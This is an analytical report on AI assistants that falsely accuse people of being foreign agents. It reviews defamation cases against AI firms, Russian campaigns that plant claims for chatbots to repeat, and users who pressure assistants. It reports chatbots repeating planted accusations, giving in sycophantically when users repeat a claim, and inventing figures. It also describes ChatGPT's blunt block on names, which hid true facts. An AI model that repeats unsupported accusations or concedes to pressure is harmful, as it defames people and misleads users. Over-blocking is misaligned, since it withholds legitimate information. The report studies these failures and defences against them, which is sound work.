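"Kremlin asset" is more ambiguous. Kash Patel, now the FBI director, sued the blogger Jim Stewartson in 2023 over posts that called him a Kremlin asset and said he had planned the January 6 riot. Stewartson did not respond, and in August 2025 Patel won a $250,000 default judgment. Raw Story's *Kash Patel loses lawsuit against blogger* (2026), which relies on Stewartson's account of the ruling, reports that a federal judge in Nevada dismissed the case in July 2026 because the court had no jurisdiction over Stewartson, who lives in California. No court weighed evidence on whether the posts were true, so an assistant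 would be wrong to cite the $250,000 as proof that a court had cleared Patel or the dismissal as support for the label.

### Who has to prove the truth

In England the speaker has to prove that a damaging statement is true. That rule shaped the case that Arron Banks, a businessman who helped fund the Brexit campaign, brought against the journalist Carole Cadwalladr. In a 2019 TED talk, she said that Banks had lied about "his covert relationship with the Russian Government".

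English courts settle on one meaning for the disputed words before they consider whether the words are true. In *Arron Banks v Carole Cadwalladr*, the meaning was that Banks had, more than once, told untruths about a secret relationship with the Russian government in relation to accepting illegal foreign funding for electoral campaigns. Cadwalladr said she had not intended to allege that he took the money. She apologised, accepted that such an allegation would be untrue and dropped her defence of truth, according to Steyn (2022). She said she had never thought Banks was a "Russian agent". The court's meaning does not include that claim, because a secret relationship with a government need not involve taking its orders.

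Cadwalladr could still argue that she had reasonably believed publishing was in the public interest. Steyn accepted this for the first year after the talk. Banks had issued a press statement about his Russian contacts that was "wholly inaccurate", and the Electoral Commission had said it had reasonable grounds to suspect he was not the true source of £8 million in loans and donations. The defence lapsed when official investigators found no evidence of an offence. In *Banks v Cadwalladr* (2023), the Court of Appeal held that Banks was entitled to damages for the period after that, which came to £35,000. His claim over a tweet failed because he had not shown that it caused serious harm.

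The trial judge had discounted the harm partly because the talk's viewers were people whose opinion was of "no consequence" to Banks. The Court of Appeal called that wrong in principle, so an AI company might struggle to argue that a false answer did no harm because the user already disliked the politician.

Chau Chak Wing, a Chinese-Australian property developer, sued over a 2017 television programme about Chinese influence in Australia. More than a million people watched it. Chau said it had portrayed him as a "Chinese agent" who had betrayed his country, according to the BBC's *Chau Chak Wing*. The judge, Rares (2021), in *Chau v Australian Broadcasting Corporation (No 3)*, considered six possible meanings and found that the programme conveyed four:

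- Chau belonged to the Chinese Communist Party and one of its advisory groups, and as such carried out the work of its secret lobbying arm, the United Front Work Department.
- He gave enormous sums to Australian parties as bribes, so that politicians would make decisions that helped China.
- He paid a $200,000 bribe to the president of the United Nations General Assembly.
- He was knowingly involved in a corrupt scheme to bribe that official.

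Rares found that the programme did not accuse Chau of espionage. It did not suggest that he had gathered secrets, and it treated spying and foreign interference as separate problems. In this report's terms, the programme made him look like an agent of influence. Rares ordered the broadcaster and its partners to pay A$590,000 and barred them from continuing to publish the four allegations. Rares had struck out their defence of truth before the trial, so the court never decided whether the allegations were true. Chau denies wrongdoing, and the programme said he had never been charged.

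The burden of proof matters most when an accusation is true but the evidence is secret. Suppose a chatbot had said in February 2026 that Eileen Wang had worked for Chinese officials, which she admitted in May. If she had sued in California before her admission, she would have had to prove the statement false. In England, the company behind the chatbot would have had to prove it true without access to her private messages.

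| Where | Who must prove truth or falsity | What protects a speaker who was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| United States, public figure | The claimant must prove the statement false | No liability without actual malice |
| United States, private person | Usually the claimant, on matters of public concern | No liability without at least negligence |
| England | The speaker must prove the statement true | Reasonable belief that publishing was in the public interest |
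| Australia | The speaker must prove the statement true | A similar defence in most states, but only since 2021 |
| Germany | The speaker, for damaging claims of fact | Careful checking, on a matter of legitimate interest |

### Public figures and private people

American public officials and public figures who sue for defamation must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the speaker acted with actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A city councillor is a public official, so the rule would normally apply to an accusation that one was secretly working for a foreign government.

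Devin Nunes, a former congressman, lost a case in October 2026 that shows how much protection the rule gives. In 2019 his committee received a package addressed to him from a Ukrainian politician whom the American government later sanctioned as a Russian agent. Maddow said on air in 2021 that Nunes had "refused" to hand it to the FBI. A former committee employee testified that the staff had turned it over about two days after it arrived. Nunes still lost because Maddow and her producer had relied on a Politico article that quoted someone familiar with the matter as saying the information had not gone to the FBI, and he had no evidence that they should have considered the article unreliable. The law professor Eugene Volokh published long extracts from the ruling in Reason.

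A speaker who relies on a responsible source can therefore be wrong without being liable. Avoiding liability would be a poor standard of accuracy for an assistant. An assistant that repeated Maddow's statement today would be ignoring sworn testimony now in a published court ruling. It is also unclear how the defence would work for a chatbot, because Maddow and her producer had relied on the Politico article, whereas nobody at an AI company reads the articles behind each answer.

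Private people in the United States need to prove much less. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a magazine falsely called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, a "Communist-fronter". The Supreme Court held that he was a private figure and that states could let private figures recover damages without proving actual malice, as long as they had to prove some fault.

*Wolston v. Reader's Digest* (1979) involved almost the same accusation that users bring to assistants. A 1974 book about the KGB had listed Ilya Wolston among "Soviet agents identified in the United States". He had pleaded guilty to contempt in 1958 for missing a grand jury appearance in a spying investigation, and newspapers had covered it, but he was never indicted for espionage. The Supreme Court held that the contempt case and its coverage had not made him a public figure, because he had not sought the publicity or tried to influence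 any public debate. A colleague or neighbour who once appeared in a news story about an investigation would probably also count as a private figure.

### Do "allegedly", "some say" or a percentage help?

Under the republication rule, someone who repeats a defamatory claim is generally as responsible for it as the person who first made it. "Some say the councillor is a Chinese agent" repeats the accusation, even with "allegedly" added. A user who posts a chatbot's accusation online also repeats it, and cannot escape liability merely by naming the chatbot as the source.

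Careful wording can sometimes reduce an accusation of guilt to one of suspicion. In a 1964 English case quoted by Rares, Lord Devlin wrote that it is possible to describe a suspicion without suggesting guilt, but that "loose talk about suspicion can very easily convey the impression" that the suspicion is well founded. Reporting that the police are investigating someone may not imply guilt, but adding a list of suspicious circumstances often will. An assistant that lists a person's ten possible links to China and then writes "none of this is proof" may still have suggested that the person is guilty.

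The programme about Chau contained caveats of this kind. It told viewers there was "no suggestion" he knew a payment to the UN official was illegal, and that he denied wrongdoing. Rares still found that the programme accused him of bribery.

English courts distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate. A speaker who makes a weaker claim has less to prove, but still has to prove it. To justify saying that there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, the speaker normally has to point to something the person did, because other people's suspicions are not enough.

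No court seems to have ruled on an accusation expressed as a percentage, such as Grok's answer of 75 to 85 per cent about Donald Trump. An English court would probably take a figure that high to mean at least that there were strong grounds for suspicion. American courts might treat it as an opinion if the chatbot listed the facts behind it and they were accurate, as Maddow's facts about the journalist were. But under *Milkovich*, an opinion can lose its protection if the stated facts are wrong or incomplete, and at least one of the remarks Grok relied on is disputed. As a public figure, Trump would also have to prove actual malice.

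Stating a very low probability is safer only if it lowers the suspicion. "Perhaps 1 in 1,000, as for any senior official" accuses nobody in particular. "Only a 10 per cent chance that your neighbour is a spy" still singles out the neighbour, because 10 per cent is thousands of times the illustrative base rate for an ordinary resident. The fixed phrases American intelligence analysts use to express probability would not solve this, since readers tend to misread them.

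### Reporting what officials have said

The main exception to the republication rule covers official proceedings. Under the fair-report privilege, which most American states recognise in some form, a speaker may give a fair and accurate account of a court case, a legislative debate or certain official documents, even if an accusation in them is false. British and Australian law have similar protections.

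In May 2018, while Chau was suing the broadcaster, an Australian MP repeated one of the bribery allegations in Parliament. Newspapers could report the MP's words because they were part of a parliamentary debate, even though the broadcaster could not defend its own version of the story. An assistant could likewise report that prosecutors have charged someone as a foreign agent, if it describes the charge accurately and attributes it to the prosecutors. The privilege would not cover an answer that presented the charge as a conviction, and it may not cover one that left out an acquittal.

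Some American courts also protect neutral reports of serious accusations that a responsible organisation makes against a public figure. In the Nunes ruling, the judges quoted an older case saying that journalists need protection when they reasonably believe a report "accurately conveys the charges made". Other courts have refused to recognise this privilege. Even where courts do recognise it, relying on it for an anonymous rumour about a neighbour would be risky, because the source is not a responsible organisation and the neighbour is not a public figure.

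### When a chatbot makes the accusation

Most of these rules assume a human speaker who knows what they are saying. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), a law firm's review of the early cases, asks who publishes an answer that exists only because a user typed a question. It could be the company, the user or nobody. This matters to someone a chatbot calls a foreign agent, because the chatbot itself has no money and cannot be sued.

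Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act has long shielded websites from liability for what other people post. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion that includes Volokh, explains why section 230 does not cover text that a company's own AI generates. Google did not rely on section 230 when it asked Adams to dismiss the Delaware case.

The first major American ruling favoured the AI company. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT falsely wrote that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

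According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Georgia law required Walters to show that people could reasonably understand the statement as "describing actual facts" about him. The court held that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably understand it that way. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, had seen repeated warnings about errors, and was using a version whose training data ended before the lawsuit began. He also established within an hour and a half that the claim was false.

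The court also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make mistakes. The judge replied that this would make developers liable for every error, however careful they were. An expert for OpenAI described its efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading, and Walters offered no evidence to the contrary. He also admitted he had suffered no damage. The law professor Eric Goldman calls the case "terrible" and thinks it gives only limited guidance for stronger ones (Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

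A case over a false answer about a councillor could easily be decided differently. The user may already suspect the councillor and be eager to believe the answer. Current assistants often search the web and attach links, so a reader has less reason to think the answer is invented. Inforrm (2026), a media law blog, suggests that warnings may also carry less weight as people trust AI more. It adds that Walters would have struggled in England too, because it is hard to show serious harm from a statement that reached one person who did not believe it.

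### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements that he says its AI tools made about him between 14 August and 17 October that year. They accused him of sexual assault, a shooting and other crimes, sometimes citing sources that he says do not exist. Google does not argue that any of the statements are true. It said publicly that the issues "mostly deal with" errors by its earlier chatbot, Bard, that it had addressed in 2023 (PPC Land, *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, 2025), although the statements he is suing over all date from 2025.

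Google argued that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). In July 2026 Adams let the case go ahead. She said *Walters* was different because the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, while in Starbuck's case nobody had yet shown which warnings users saw. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

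Her ruling is little indication of whether Starbuck will win, because at this stage a claim in Delaware only has to be possible. Some of his allegations come from the chatbot itself, which supposedly told him that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 people, and that Google had deliberately biased it against people whose politics its executives disliked. Chatbots readily invent such figures and explanations. Adams called the bias theory "sensational" but declined to rule out these claims before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

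Starbuck must also prove actual malice, since both sides agree for now that he is a public figure. He has to prove that state of mind in the people responsible for the publication, so showing that the model was reckless would not suffice. Adams noted that few cases explain who those people are when a large team builds and runs an AI. She did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had accepted that it could for the purposes of its motion.

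### Munich: Google's own words

German judges have gone further. In September 2025 a Hamburg court barred xAI from repeating a false statement by Grok about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. On 28 May 2026 a Munich court ruled against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries it shows above search results. When someone searched for a publisher's name and the German word for a scam, the overview began with "Yes" and linked the company to dubious business practices. It also connected two publishing companies with other firms accused of tricking people into subscriptions.

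Google argued that it should be treated as a search engine, which in Germany is normally liable only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court disagreed, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). The overview used Google's own words and structure. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms, and the first page did not mention the publishers. If Google were not liable for the claim, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, because no website had made it.

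Google also argued that users know to check AI answers. The judges replied that the overview did not warn readers that it might be unreliable, and that it would be much less useful if people had to check every link. They treated the general description of the business as an opinion, but said it lost its protection because it rested on an invented connection. An assistant that called a politician "practically a Russian agent" because of a payment that never happened would have the same problem.

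The publishers won only in part. The court refused to ban a statement that they worked with a debt collector, because it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and the publishers had not proved it false. It also refused to ban a sentence that did not appear in either overview. The order is a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It does not award damages. Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*). The company said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", but according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026), it did not explain how these errors differ from AI Overviews in general.

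### What notice of an error changes

A company is in a much worse position if it was told about a false statement and did nothing than if it did not know. Starbuck says that he alerted Google in posts on X in 2023 and 2024, and that its legal department received letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If he can show that the letters identified the false claims and reached people who could have fixed them, he will have evidence of actual malice. Adams has not seen the letters and does not know what they contain.

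The Munich publishers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process the emailed complaint and sent them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days later a search still produced a similar summary. The court left open whether Google would have had to check the claims without a complaint, but held that once it received one, it could have compared the overview with its own sources.

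An official finding can have the same effect as a complaint. Cadwalladr lost her public-interest defence on 29 April 2020, when the Electoral Commission accepted the National Crime Agency's conclusion that there was no evidence Banks had committed an offence. The agency had also received no evidence that he acted as an agent for a third party. Claims about his funding that had been lawful in 2019 were no longer lawful unless accompanied by those findings. An assistant that learned about the case from articles published in 2019 could repeat the old suspicion for years.

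A newspaper can correct the page that contains an error, but a chatbot may produce the same false claim in different words the next day. Google told the Munich court that it had updated its system and the texts were gone. The judges upheld the injunction anyway, because nobody could reliably rule out that the claims would return.

### Would liability make assistants silent?

One objection is that a company can avoid these lawsuits by having its assistant refuse to discuss anyone accused of anything. Even a weak case is expensive to fight. Goldman counted at least six lawyers from three firms defending OpenAI against Walters.

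In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. He had actually helped expose the bribery. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off its answers when they contained his name or those of several other people. The block kept the false story out of ChatGPT's answers, but it also kept out the fact that Hood was the whistleblower.

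The law does not require such a crude response. A company can safely let its assistant report what Victor Manuel Rocha and Nathan Gill admitted in court, because it can defend the answer as true or as a fair report of a court case, even in England. The Munich ruling does not stop Google from linking to articles about the publishers, either. The court objected to claims that Google could have seen were unsupported by reading the pages it cited.

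The objection is stronger for suspicions that are reasonable but unproven. Newspapers sometimes publish these after months of work and accept the legal risk because exposing wrongdoing is their job. An AI company gains very little from any single answer, so it has less reason to take that risk. Voters lose something important if its assistant refuses to summarise a well-documented investigation of a senator, but much less if it refuses to speculate about a neighbour whom no official or journalist has ever accused.

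Strict defamation law in one country could lead AI companies to refuse to answer in others. Nunes lost in New York despite evidence that Maddow was wrong, but in London or Sydney he would not have had to prove actual malice. A company that wanted one rule for all its users might choose the strictest country's. The Munich judges said their injunction was not limited to Germany, because other EU countries have to recognise it. Companies can adapt answers to local law, as search engines already do, but that takes more work than refusing everywhere.

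## How do outsiders plant false accusations for assistants to repeat?

Outsiders plant a false accusation by publishing it where an assistant will search, before anyone reliable has written about it. In October 2026 this worked within about a day against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. The false accusation was of sexual assault, but the same steps could plant a story that a politician secretly works for a foreign government.

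### The Talarico video

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video of a man who said Talarico had assaulted him in 2012 at a San Antonio middle school. Talarico had taught there from 2011 to 2013, and the account used the name of a real former pupil. When a reporter called the pupil the next day for Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), the pupil said that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him or behaved oddly towards him. He thought someone had taken his pictures from Facebook.

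*Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, describes in the most detail how the video spread. Someone opened the account in September and waited a month before posting. Fifteen bots shared the video at once, and then a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account.

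Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that has long posted fake whistleblowers. In 2024 the group spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president. Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, found that accounts sharing the new material had also shared the group's earlier videos, and he called the link likely, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). The Russian embassy, which has previously denied interfering in American elections, did not immediately comment. Two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees said Russia was running a wider campaign against candidates, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to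 vote* (2026).

Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked AI products whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim. The pages AI Overview cited did not mention the matter, much like those cited in the overview that a Munich court had ruled against in May. Both companies had announced election safeguards in September. Neither responded to NewsGuard, the Council on Foreign Relations reports.

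A plain "yes" to NewsGuard's question would have been badly misleading, because the former pupil had not accused anyone. An assistant could not have phoned him, but it could have noticed that the story came from a single unverified account. Lead Stories searched two news services on 21 October and found no established outlet reporting the accusation.

An online detector rated the footage more than 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated. That is good evidence that the video was fake, but an actor could have told the same lie on camera without being flagged. The pupil's denial is better evidence because it also contradicts the accusation itself.

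### A planted story about a Russian agent

Storm-1516 has also falsely accused a politician of being a foreign agent. It targeted Marcus Faber, the head of the German parliament's defence committee and a firm supporter of Ukraine, with a deepfake video in which a former adviser from his office appeared to reveal that he was a Russian secret agent. Pro-Russian influencers in Germany then spread such fakes on social media, according to *Storm-1516* by EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers.

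New Geopolitics dates the start of the story to 5 November 2024, the day before Germany's governing coalition broke up. *Storm-1516 and R-FBI* (Smirnova, Schwarz and Nazari, 2025) reports that someone had soon registered more than a hundred fake news sites with German names. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether chatbots repeated the story about Faber.

A Russian operation may accuse a pro-Ukraine politician of working for Russia because the label does most damage among voters who dislike Russia, and those are the voters the politician depends on. An assistant therefore cannot rule out Moscow as the source of an accusation that someone is spying for Moscow.

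Intelligence services planted such claims long before chatbots existed. In 1968 Julius Mader, an East German author, published *Who's Who in CIA*, which listed about 3,000 people as American intelligence officers. Ladislav Bittman, a Czechoslovak intelligence officer who defected that year, later said his service had helped prepare the book and that only about half the names were genuine. If he was right, anyone who believed or rejected the whole list would have been wrong about some 1,500 people.

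### Training data and live search

A planted claim can reach a chatbot's answers through the text used to train its model or through a web search made when a user asks a question. Training is the slower route, because a company releases a model months after collecting the text. A claim that gets in this way may persist until the company trains a replacement. Researchers call deliberate attempts to plant claims in training text "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots.

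Live search is much faster. The assistant looks up the question and summarises some of the pages it finds, so a new page can change its answers within hours. The false answers about Talarico almost certainly came from search, because the video was only a day old.

Tracing an assistant's false claim to a particular page can be hard. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. Google said its overviews sometimes draw on several pages.

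Search is most vulnerable where there is a data void, a subject on which little reliable information exists yet, because planted claims then fill the results. Invented events usually fall into a data void, even when they involve a famous person, because nobody has written about something that did not happen. Journalists had written a great deal about Talarico, but nothing about this pupil's accusation, because there had never been one. The planted posts were therefore the closest match for anyone who searched for it on 20 October.

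The problem is worse for little-known people. If someone plants five pages calling a senator a Chinese agent, and there are already 5,000 pages about the senator, the planted ones make up about 0.1 per cent of the total. If the target is a councillor with only three existing pages, they make up five out of eight. The senator also has staff to issue a denial and reporters who will check the story, while a little-known person probably has neither.

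An American fraud case suggests that such a void is easy to fill. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the FBI alleges an Oregon man used "poisoned" AI Overviews to convince women that he was a professional football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. He allegedly planted flattering claims about himself, but someone with a grudge could try to plant damaging ones about a colleague.

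Voids also differ between languages. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attributed this to the government's control of Chinese-language media. Two residents of Arcadia who ask about the same councillor, one in Chinese and one in English, may therefore get different answers. Searching in several languages can help, because the only article debunking a claim may be in a language the user cannot read.

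### How often chatbots repeat planted claims

Published estimates of how often chatbots repeat false stories range from 5 per cent of answers to about a third, largely because researchers asked different questions and counted different things as failures. In 2024 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 19 false stories from a Russian network. The testers asked about each story neutrally, then with a leading question that assumed it was true, and finally as a "malign actor" who wanted the chatbot to write disinformation. The chatbots repeated the stories in 31.75 per cent of their answers. According to Lawfare, they had failed to identify sites with names like "Boston Times" as Russian propaganda.

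NewsGuard next investigated the Pravda network, a large group of websites that translate and republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, says that a company in Russian-occupied Crimea manages the sites. In March 2025, NewsGuard concluded in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* that the network was publishing for chatbots rather than human readers. DW reports that NewsGuard put 15 of the network's false claims to ten chatbots in the same three styles. According to the AI Incident Database, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55 per cent of responses, refuted them in 48.22 per cent and gave no answer in the rest.

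A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that assistants repeated false claims far less often. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each from Britain and four times each from Switzerland. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim.

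In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard tested newer chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. They asked one neutral and one leading question about each story and left out the malign requests. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

| Test | Chatbots | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2024 | 10 | 19 stories, each asked neutrally, leadingly and as a malign actor | 31.75% repeated the story |
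| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 15 claims, asked in the same three ways | 33.55% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13 questions, asked eight times per chatbot | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 15 stories, each asked neutrally and leadingly | About 25% failed to debunk the story clearly |

The malign requests could account for much of the difference. They made up a third of NewsGuard's questions, so chatbots that obeyed all of them and made no other mistakes would have scored 33.3 per cent, almost exactly the 2025 result. That is probably not what happened, but the overall figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules, and that it did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

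The paper's own figure of 5 per cent may be too low, because companies could already have corrected the answers to the five questions taken from NewsGuard's report, which had been public for more than a month. The rate also differed greatly between products. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 14 of the 21 bad answers and was much less consistent than the others when asked the same question again.

The researchers think that chatbots cited Pravda sites because they found few other sources. All 34 answers that cited the sites were replies to NewsGuard's very specific questions or to the team's own questions about obscure stories. If the network had successfully groomed the models, the team argues, its sites should have turned up for all kinds of questions. Only four of the 34 answers used the sites to support a false claim, but about a third of the others presented them as one side of "conflicting reports".

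This evidence does not rule out deliberate planting, because an outsider can fill a void on purpose. The researchers accept that possibility but doubt it explains their results, since the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

They also consider the risk to ordinary users small, because a false claim gets through only if a user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards then fail. This is much less reassuring when a user asks whether a little-known councillor works for China than when the question is about the war in Ukraine, which thousands of journalists cover. The question about the councillor is already very specific and about a poorly covered topic.

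NPR's test may also understate the risk that assistants will repeat a new accusation, because NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story in the test. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links.

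Ordinary search may be no safer than asking a chatbot. NPR also checked the first page of results from four search engines, and counted a failure if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above the results failed more often, and Bing's failed most of the time.

### Defences and their costs

An assistant can trace an accusation to its first source before repeating it. Meta AI failed to do this when NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. It attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, but a pro-Russian network had spread it in a video imitating the magazine. *Le Point* had never reported the claim, so a search of its website should have raised doubts.

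Some first sources are harder to recognize as fake. In August 2026 OpenAI exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank behind a campaign believed to be Russian. Its website carried genuine academic work under the wrong authors' names, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation*. Its list of experts included people who had died before the institute existed. An assistant could discover that only by checking the experts one by one, which makes answers slower and more expensive. OpenAI said the campaign had little impact.

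Copies of a story add nothing to the evidence for it, and Storm-1516 produces them in huge numbers. Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026) counted 34 false claims from the group about France and Germany since January 2025, which appeared in 175,000 posts and articles, an average of more than 5,000 per claim. AI can easily reword the copies, so an assistant can't rely on matching text to recognise them. Ignoring copies can also make a true story look poorly supported. A newspaper's well-documented scoop will count as one report even after fifty others have repeated it, so the assistant has to judge the documents themselves.

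A company can also block known propaganda sites. That would have removed the Pravda links from Copilot's answers, but it does little against newly registered sites and nothing against videos on X.

When reliable coverage is thin or very new, an assistant can say so, as some search engines already do, though inconsistently. The warning has to come early in the answer. Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation of the story about the soldiers, but only in the sixth paragraph. Wack told NPR he doubted a caveat was much of a defence if users had to "scroll through seven things repeating disinformation" to reach it. Even with a prominent warning, an answer spreads the accusation to people who had never heard it, so an assistant asked for a general biography of Talarico should probably leave the video out.

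Waiting for independent confirmation would have prevented the false answers about Talarico, and the wait could have been short, since Lead Stories published its fact-check on 21 October. But Texans were already voting, and if the accusation had been true, even a day's delay would have kept it from people who wanted to know. For a private person the wait may never end, because no journalist is likely to investigate an anonymous post about somebody's neighbour. The assistant would have to keep saying that it had found no reliable report.

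Companies often correct individual answers after someone complains. Microsoft's search engine no longer produces AI summaries for the failed questions NPR sent it. This helps the people in those stories but does not protect the next person who is falsely accused.

### When a true story looks planted

An assistant that is too wary of planted stories will dismiss some true ones. The 2006 tip about Victor Manuel Rocha, for example, looked like a smear but was true. Someone who has been truthfully accused also has a motive to call the accusation foreign disinformation, and a user who supports that person may repeat the excuse.

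In October 2020, the New York Post published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, whose father was running for president. Twitter blocked links to the story for about two days. Fifty-one former intelligence officials wrote that the emails' release had "the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation", but said they had no evidence of Russian involvement. Prosecutors later used data from the laptop as evidence at Hunter Biden's 2024 trial on gun charges. A jury convicted him, and his father pardoned him.

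A document can be true even if Russia is proven to have spread it. In 2016, Russian military intelligence stole and leaked Democratic Party emails that were largely genuine. An assistant has to consider separately who spread a claim and whether it is true. A link to Storm-1516 is strong evidence against a claim, because the group specialises in fabrications. The fact that a claim would please the Kremlin is much weaker evidence, since plenty of true stories would too.

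Alyukov and colleagues cite research which found that panic about disinformation can lower trust in the media and make people more sceptical of credible reporting. They add that the people running Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

Prosecutors charged Eileen Wang, the mayor of a small city, in May 2026. In the first hour or two, a crude filter for planted stories might have rejected the news because it was so recent and concerned a small-city mayor. But an assistant that looked for the original source would have found the announcement on the Justice Department's website and could have reported the charge at once.

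## How do users push an assistant towards an accusation?

Users push an assistant towards an accusation by asking in ways that make "yes" the easiest answer, many without meaning to. Assistants often give in. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that in studies from 2023 and 2024, simply asking "Are you sure?" led chat models to drop a correct answer on 10 to 80 per cent of questions, depending on the model and the wording.

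### Four people who ask the same question

Suppose four people ask an assistant, "Is my neighbour spying for China?"

One user has just read about Eileen Wang and is curious. They need a short answer about how rare spies are and what real evidence looks like. Responding with a crisis line will seem absurd, and listing warning signs may create a suspicion the user didn't have.

Another user, an engineer at a defence company, has a neighbour who keeps asking about work and has offered a paid trip to Shanghai. The engineer needs to know whom to tell, probably the company's security officer. If the assistant dismisses the worry, a real approach by a foreign agent may go unreported, but if it agrees that the neighbour is a spy, the engineer may confront someone who was only being friendly.

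A user in a dispute over a fence wants the assistant to say something they can quote to smear the other person. This user is entitled to whatever is on the public record, but even a sentence such as "there are some concerning signs" is enough for a smear. An assistant may write the whole post if it mistakes this user for the engineer, but it will insult the engineer if it suspects everyone of malice.

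The last has a persecutory belief, meaning they remain convinced, despite contrary evidence, that other people are watching or plotting against them. This person needs calm, contact with people they trust and often medical help. If the assistant treats them as a security case and interprets the neighbour's deliveries, it gives them new material for the belief. If it bluntly tells them they are deluded, they may decide the assistant is part of the plot.

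An assistant usually cannot tell from one message which description fits a user, and some users fit more than one. Confirming the accusation is the only mistake that harms the neighbour in all four cases.

### Forms of pressure

Users sometimes ask questions that assume guilt. For example, a user asks, "How does my councillor hide her payments from Beijing?" and the assistant explains how people use shell companies and relatives' bank accounts. This may all be true of other people, but the assistant has accepted that the councillor receives payments. It should first say that it knows of no such payments.

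Users can upload documents that are forged or one-sided. For example, a user uploads a councillor's bank statement showing $40,000 from a company in Shanghai and asks what it proves. The assistant replies that the statement "strongly suggests a covert relationship". But the assistant cannot check with the bank that the statement is genuine, and even a genuine statement might come without the contract showing that the councillor had sold the company a warehouse.

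Users can push an assistant towards an accusation by repeating it, without offering any documents. For example, the assistant says it has found no evidence, and the user answers "Look harder", then "You're protecting her", then "Everyone here knows". On the fourth attempt, the assistant concedes that there are "legitimate questions about her loyalties". The user has supplied no new evidence, so the assistant's estimate of the probability that she is an agent should be the same as it was at the start.

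A user can also ask for "just a number, I won't hold you to it", as Montini did when he asked Grok to rate Trump from 1 to 100. If the assistant says 35 per cent, the answer sounds cautious because it is below half, but it is 350 times the illustrative base rate for a senior official.

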